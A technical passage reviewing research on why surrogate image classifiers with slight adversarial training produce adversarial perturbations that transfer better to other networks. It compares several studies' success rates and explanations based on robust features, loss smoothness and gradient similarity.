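Slight adversarial training uses a perturbation budget far smaller than an attacker's. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* tested it on ImageNet with ten ResNet-50 surrogates, one with standard training and nine with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. The attack used each surrogate to perturb the same 1,000 images, one from each class, towards a randomly assigned wrong class. It had a budget of 16/255 and ran for 300 steps with momentum, random resizing and smoothed gradients. An attempt succeeded only if the target model chose the assigned class, which is much harder than causing an arbitrary error.

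The table shows success rates for three of the surrogates. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

| Target | Standard surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Success peaked at a training budget of about 0.1 for every convolutional target and continued to fall as the budget rose above 1. At a budget of 1, the robust surrogate was already worse than the standard one against DenseNet-121. Success against transformers peaked at a larger budget.

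An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is much smaller than the attack's. It changes each of the 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet input by about 0.07/255 if spread evenly. The attack's budget of 16/255 per value allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 24, about 240 times as much.

The best training budget also depends on the attack. The attack used for the table directly raises the network's raw score for the wrong class. With the more common cross-entropy loss, a training budget of 1 beat 0.1 against eight of the ten targets. Against VGG-16, for example, success rose from 9.6% with the standard surrogate to 59.4% at 0.1 and 69.3% at 1. With both attacks, slightly robust surrogates transferred better than standard ones.

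*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* suggests that the decline at high budgets occurs because a very robust surrogate doesn't use many of the non-robust features that ordinary targets use. In the two-measurement example, an attacker whose surrogate uses only the large measurement has no reason to change the small one. With a budget of 0.1, the attack lowers the large measurement from 0.5 to 0.4 and leaves the small one at 0.05. A target that scales both measurements and adds them gets 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, which is still correct. An attack designed on a surrogate that uses both measurements would have lowered the sum to −0.2.

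When the targets had been adversarially trained with a budget of 3, examples from the standard surrogate hardly transferred, and success rose substantially with the surrogate's robustness. How robust a surrogate should be therefore depends on how robust its targets are. The robust-first hypothesis is mainly about ordinary targets, for which transfer success rises and then falls as the surrogate becomes more robust.

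### Are only the most brittle features harmful?

If only the most brittle features harm transfer, as Zhang, Cho and colleagues argued in 2021, we would expect transfer to peak when the surrogate is slightly robust. Training against tiny perturbations should remove those features and leave the moderately brittle ones.

Adding a third measurement to the example shows how much the most brittle features could hurt transfer. Suppose the surrogate weights its three measurements by 2, 20 and 100, and the third is an extremely brittle pattern that no target uses. An attack with an ℓ2 limit follows the gradient, (2, 20, 100), which has length 102. Only about 20% (20/102) of the budget goes to the second measurement, the small one that the targets share. If slight adversarial training removes the third measurement, that fraction rises to over 99%.

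If this account is right, the surrogate's gradient should also become more like those of its targets. In the example, a target gradient of (2, 20, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the original surrogate's gradient and 1 with the slightly robust surrogate's.

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* reports something similar for the networks' internal representations. Its test, introduced earlier, checks whether images altered to match in the surrogate's representation also match in the target's. These are the average cosine similarities on ImageNet:

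| Target | Standard surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 | Training budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

The paper concludes that slightly robust networks share features with every network tested, while standard networks may share few features with one another. But it measures this with a transfer attack that targets the representation instead of the class. Anything that makes a surrogate's attacks transfer better could raise these scores, even if the networks shared no more features. Separate evidence on gradients, discussed below, goes against the predicted rise in similarity.

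### Surrogates without batch normalization

Benz and colleagues made surrogates more robust without adversarial training by leaving out batch normalization, which they had found favours learning non-robust features. This raised the average success rate of a plain iterative attack on ImageNet from 74.2% to 90.3% with a ResNet-50 surrogate and from 51.3% to 64.5% with a VGG-19.

These averages include a target with the surrogate's own architecture, against which nearly every attack succeeds. Excluding that target gives slightly larger gains, from 69.1% to 88.7% and from 41.6% to 57.8%. For the ResNet-50 surrogate, the biggest improvement was against Inception-V3, from 34.2% to 72.1%. The average gain was smaller with stronger attacks, partly because their success rates were already high.

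On CIFAR-10, the average for a ResNet-18 surrogate rose from 71.4% to 89.6%. Transfer to AlexNet, a much older design, improved from 24.7% to 41.5%.

These effects are large, but leaving out batch normalization changes several things at once. The ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images fell from 76.5% to 71.6%, while its accuracy under a small ℓ2 attack rose from 19.5% to 28.0%. Lower clean accuracy probably doesn't explain the better transfer, since attacks made on a less accurate surrogate normally transfer less well.

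Without batch normalization, the loss around each image was also closer to linear. Benz and colleagues found that LIGS, their measure of how little the loss gradient changes near an image, was higher throughout training. The surrogate could therefore transfer better because its gradient is more reliable, regardless of which features it uses.

A larger gain in robustness didn't bring a larger improvement in transfer either. Leaving out batch normalization raised VGG-19's accuracy under the small attack from 6.9% to 16.5%, but it improved VGG-19's transfer less than it improved ResNet-50's. Two surrogates are too few to establish a pattern.

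### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but its gradients less like the target's. They expect this trade-off to govern transfer when the surrogate is accurate and the attack is strong. It can explain, without referring to robust features, why transfer peaks when the surrogate is slightly robust.

They measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, taken with respect to the image instead of the weights and averaged over images. A lower value means a smoother network.

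They adapt an earlier theorem that gives a lower bound on the probability of transfer. In simplified form,

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge C - k\sqrt{1-S}$$

where $S$ is the lowest cosine similarity between the two networks' loss gradients over the data, and $C$ and $k$ are positive. Three properties of the surrogate raise $C$:

- The attack fools the surrogate more often.
- The surrogate makes fewer mistakes on unaltered images.
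- The surrogate's loss is smoother.

The target's accuracy and smoothness also affect the bound, but the attacker can't change them.

To see why smoothness matters, suppose a perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ has to raise the surrogate's loss by $r$ to fool it. If the curvature is at most $\sigma$, bending of the loss surface can contribute no more than $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\varepsilon^2$ to that rise. The gradient has to supply the rest, so the perturbation must move at least this far along it:

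$$\frac{r - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\varepsilon^2}{\|\nabla_x \ell\|}$$

If $r$, $\varepsilon$ and the gradient's length all equal 1, the perturbation must move at least 0.8 along the gradient for a smooth surrogate with $\sigma = 0.4$. For a rougher surrogate with $\sigma = 1.6$, moving 0.2 may be enough, and the perturbation's success can depend on bends in the loss surface that exist only in the surrogate.

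Gradient similarity determines how much of this movement carries over to the target. If the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and target's gradients is $S$, unit vectors along them are $\sqrt{2-2S}$ apart. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can therefore move up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$ less far along the target's gradient than along the surrogate's.

This guarantee is too weak to predict actual success rates. Once $S$ is 0.5 or lower, the possible loss is at least as large as the whole budget, so the perturbation may not move along the target's gradient at all. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured average similarities between a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, and all were below 0.2. The theorem identifies plausible influences on transfer, but the evidence for how much they matter comes from experiments.

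### How slight robustness could be best

Adversarial training penalizes curvature in the loss. Its loss equals the ordinary loss plus the largest increase that an attack can cause within the training budget, $b$. Near a minimum of the loss, that increase is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma b^2$, where $\sigma$ is the curvature, so a larger budget penalizes curvature more strongly.

The numbers below are invented to show how a peak could arise if smoothness rises quickly at first while gradient similarity falls gradually. The last column is gradient similarity times the fraction of the perturbation that lies along the surrogate's gradient, a rough measure of how far the perturbation moves along the target's gradient.

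| Training budget | Gradient similarity | Fraction along surrogate's gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| Small | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.144 |
| Large | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Very large | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

Adversarially training the surrogate with a small perturbation budget doubles its smoothness and only slightly reduces its similarity to the target. Larger budgets add little smoothness but keep reducing similarity, so transfer peaks at a small budget. This peak doesn't depend on the order in which the surrogate learned its features.

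The same explanation applies to defended targets. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks and networks trained with penalties on image gradients aligned especially well with one another. If making the surrogate more robust brings its gradients closer to those of a defended target, transfer success should rise with robustness over a much wider range, as it did in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*.

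Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reduces similarity to ordinary networks by changing the training data, since many adversarial images differ from natural ones in ways that natural images never differ from each other. They tested this with four other ways of altering the data. Mixing pairs of images, pasting patches from one image into another and softening the labels all lowered gradient similarity considerably. Masking out parts of images lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10 and made little difference on ImageNette.

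Softening the labels made the surrogates smoother but reduced similarity. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack success rate against VGG-16 from 71.4% to 44.8% at a budget of 8/255, so the added smoothness didn't make up for the loss of similarity. Combining SAM, which improved similarity, with a penalty on image gradients, which improved smoothness, worked better than either alone. On ImageNette, the combination reached 76.6% against VGG-16 at the same budget, compared with 58.7% for SAM and 68.5% for the penalty.

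The fall in gradient similarity is evidence against the idea that slight adversarial training works by removing brittle features that no target uses. Removing such features should have raised the similarity, at least at small training budgets. The idea fits SAM better, because SAM raised gradient similarity, and Crawford and colleagues found that SAM removed many weaknesses specific to one network.

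The two accounts could both be partly right. Very brittle features might be one cause of a rough loss surface, and similarity to ordinary targets might fall at large training budgets because the surrogate ignores features that those targets use. The smoothness account does show that better transfer from a slightly robust surrogate isn't enough to establish that robust features are the cause, though they may still contribute.

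### Two recent comparisons

Two studies from late 2025 seem to disagree about robust surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures with a budget of 2/255. Its main comparison used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* compared nine attacks across 181 models and took its defended networks from a public robustness benchmark.

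The table gives the targets' average error rates, including mistakes they would have made without an attack. For the second study, the robust surrogate is the one with median robustness among the defended models.

| Study | Attack budget | Ordinary target: standard surrogate | Ordinary target: robust surrogate | Defended target: standard surrogate | Defended target: robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
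| *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet | 16/255 | 67.1% | 73.4% | 51.9% | 86.8% |
| *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ImageNet | 4/255 | 57.4% | 32.4% | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| Same study, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 77.4% | 26.8% | 14.8% | 21.3% |

Both studies found that robust surrogates were better against defended targets. Against ordinary targets, robust surrogates were slightly better in the first study and far worse in the second.

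The attack budget probably explains much of this difference. In *Defense That Attacks*, it was eight times the surrogates' training budget, large enough to change even the robust features the surrogates had learned. The other study used the same budgets as the robustness benchmark, 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Its defended surrogates were chosen because they resist attacks of that size, so many of the perturbations may not have fooled even the surrogate.

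Results from Zhang, Hu and colleagues show the effect of the attack budget more directly, because nothing else changes within each row. The first figure in each cell is the success rate with a standard surrogate, and the second is with an adversarially trained one.

| Target | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 42.3% → 50.3% | 71.4% → 82.7% | 90.6% → 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 70.7% → 65.3% | 93.0% → 92.2% | 98.6% → 98.6% |
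| ImageNette, VGG-16 | 11.2% → 14.7% | 28.7% → 52.1% | 61.7% → 96.5% |
| ImageNette, DenseNet-121 | 17.5% → 20.5% | 42.7% → 68.7% | 81.4% → 98.8% |

On ImageNette, the adversarially trained surrogate's advantage grew from about 3 points at a perturbation budget of 4/255 to 17 or more at 16/255. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained surrogate did worse against DenseNet-121 at the smallest budget.

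How much slight robustness helps also depends on the dataset. In the representation test, the standard surrogate scored 0.736 against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.333 on ImageNet. The best score on CIFAR-10 was 0.749, at training budgets of 0.03 to 0.05. Standard CIFAR-10 networks may already have more in common, which would leave less for slight robustness to improve.

The weak correlations between robustness and transfer in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* don't contradict transfer peaking at slight robustness. The surrogates and targets were all defended networks. Networks built to resist attacks of 8/255, an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.7, are probably far more robust than the best surrogates for ordinary targets, so comparing them would miss the range where slight robustness helps.

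With only ten surrogates, a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9. The study therefore gives no good reason to choose the most robust of several defended surrogates, but its results don't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

Results from LGV, one of its attacks, provide indirect evidence that these surrogates were too robust for ordinary targets. LGV's extra training isn't adversarial, so it may remove some of the surrogate's robustness. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV caused a 95.5% error rate on ordinary targets, while no other attack exceeded 33%. LGV also attacks a collection of networks instead of one, so the loss of robustness may explain only part of the difference.

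*Defense That Attacks* remains harder to reconcile with a peak at a training budget as low as 0.1. Its robust surrogates were trained with a budget of 2/255, which allows an ℓ2 distance of about 3, yet they beat the standard ones in 27 of 32 pairings with ordinary targets. Most of the exceptions involved related architectures. For example, when DenseNet-121 attacked DenseNet-201, the standard surrogate reduced accuracy to 8.5% and the robust one to 12.0%.

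One possible reason is that this study counted any error as a success, whereas the ImageNet results with the peak at 0.1 required a particular wrong class. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that an untargeted attack at 16/255 may succeed by damaging the image, even if the two networks share no adversarial direction. It recommends a budget of 4/255, or requiring a particular wrong class at 16/255. Perturbations from robust networks may be especially damaging to visible content, because those networks rely on it more. Repeating the comparison with targeted attacks would show how much of the robust surrogates' 6-point advantage against ordinary targets remains.

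### Slight adversarial training compared with early stopping

If early stopping helps by limiting a surrogate's reliance on brittle features, a method that suppresses such features directly should help in the same situations. Gubri and colleagues compared the two methods using a plain attack with a budget of 4/255:

| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full standard training | 17.8% | 56.1% |
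| Early stopping | 20.0% | 70.2% |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7% | 62.5% |

On ImageNet, slight adversarial training nearly tripled the success rate, while early stopping barely changed it. On CIFAR-10, early stopping raised it by more than twice as much as slight adversarial training did. The two methods therefore probably work in different ways, or at least to different extents on the two datasets.

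The low CIFAR-10 result could also come from a poorly chosen training budget, because the useful range for that dataset seems narrow. In the representation test against VGG-16, the score was 0.749 at a budget of 0.05 but only 0.728 at 0.1, below the standard surrogate's 0.736. A fairer comparison would tune the training budget as carefully as the stopping epoch.

Even the large gain on ImageNet doesn't show that robust features cause better transfer. Gubri and colleagues point out that adversarially trained networks also lie in flatter regions of the loss surface with respect to their weights, so their own explanation, flatness, could also account for the gain.

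If early stopping improves transfer by making the surrogate slightly robust, the best early checkpoint would have to resist tiny perturbations better than the final network does. Wang and Horne saw no lasting rise in attack success late in training, but their smallest budget was 1/255, which allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.22 on CIFAR-10. That is at least four times the training budgets that gave the best representation scores on that dataset. Attacking successive checkpoints with ℓ2 budgets of 0.01 to 0.1 would test whether networks lose robustness late in training at the scale that seems to matter for transfer.
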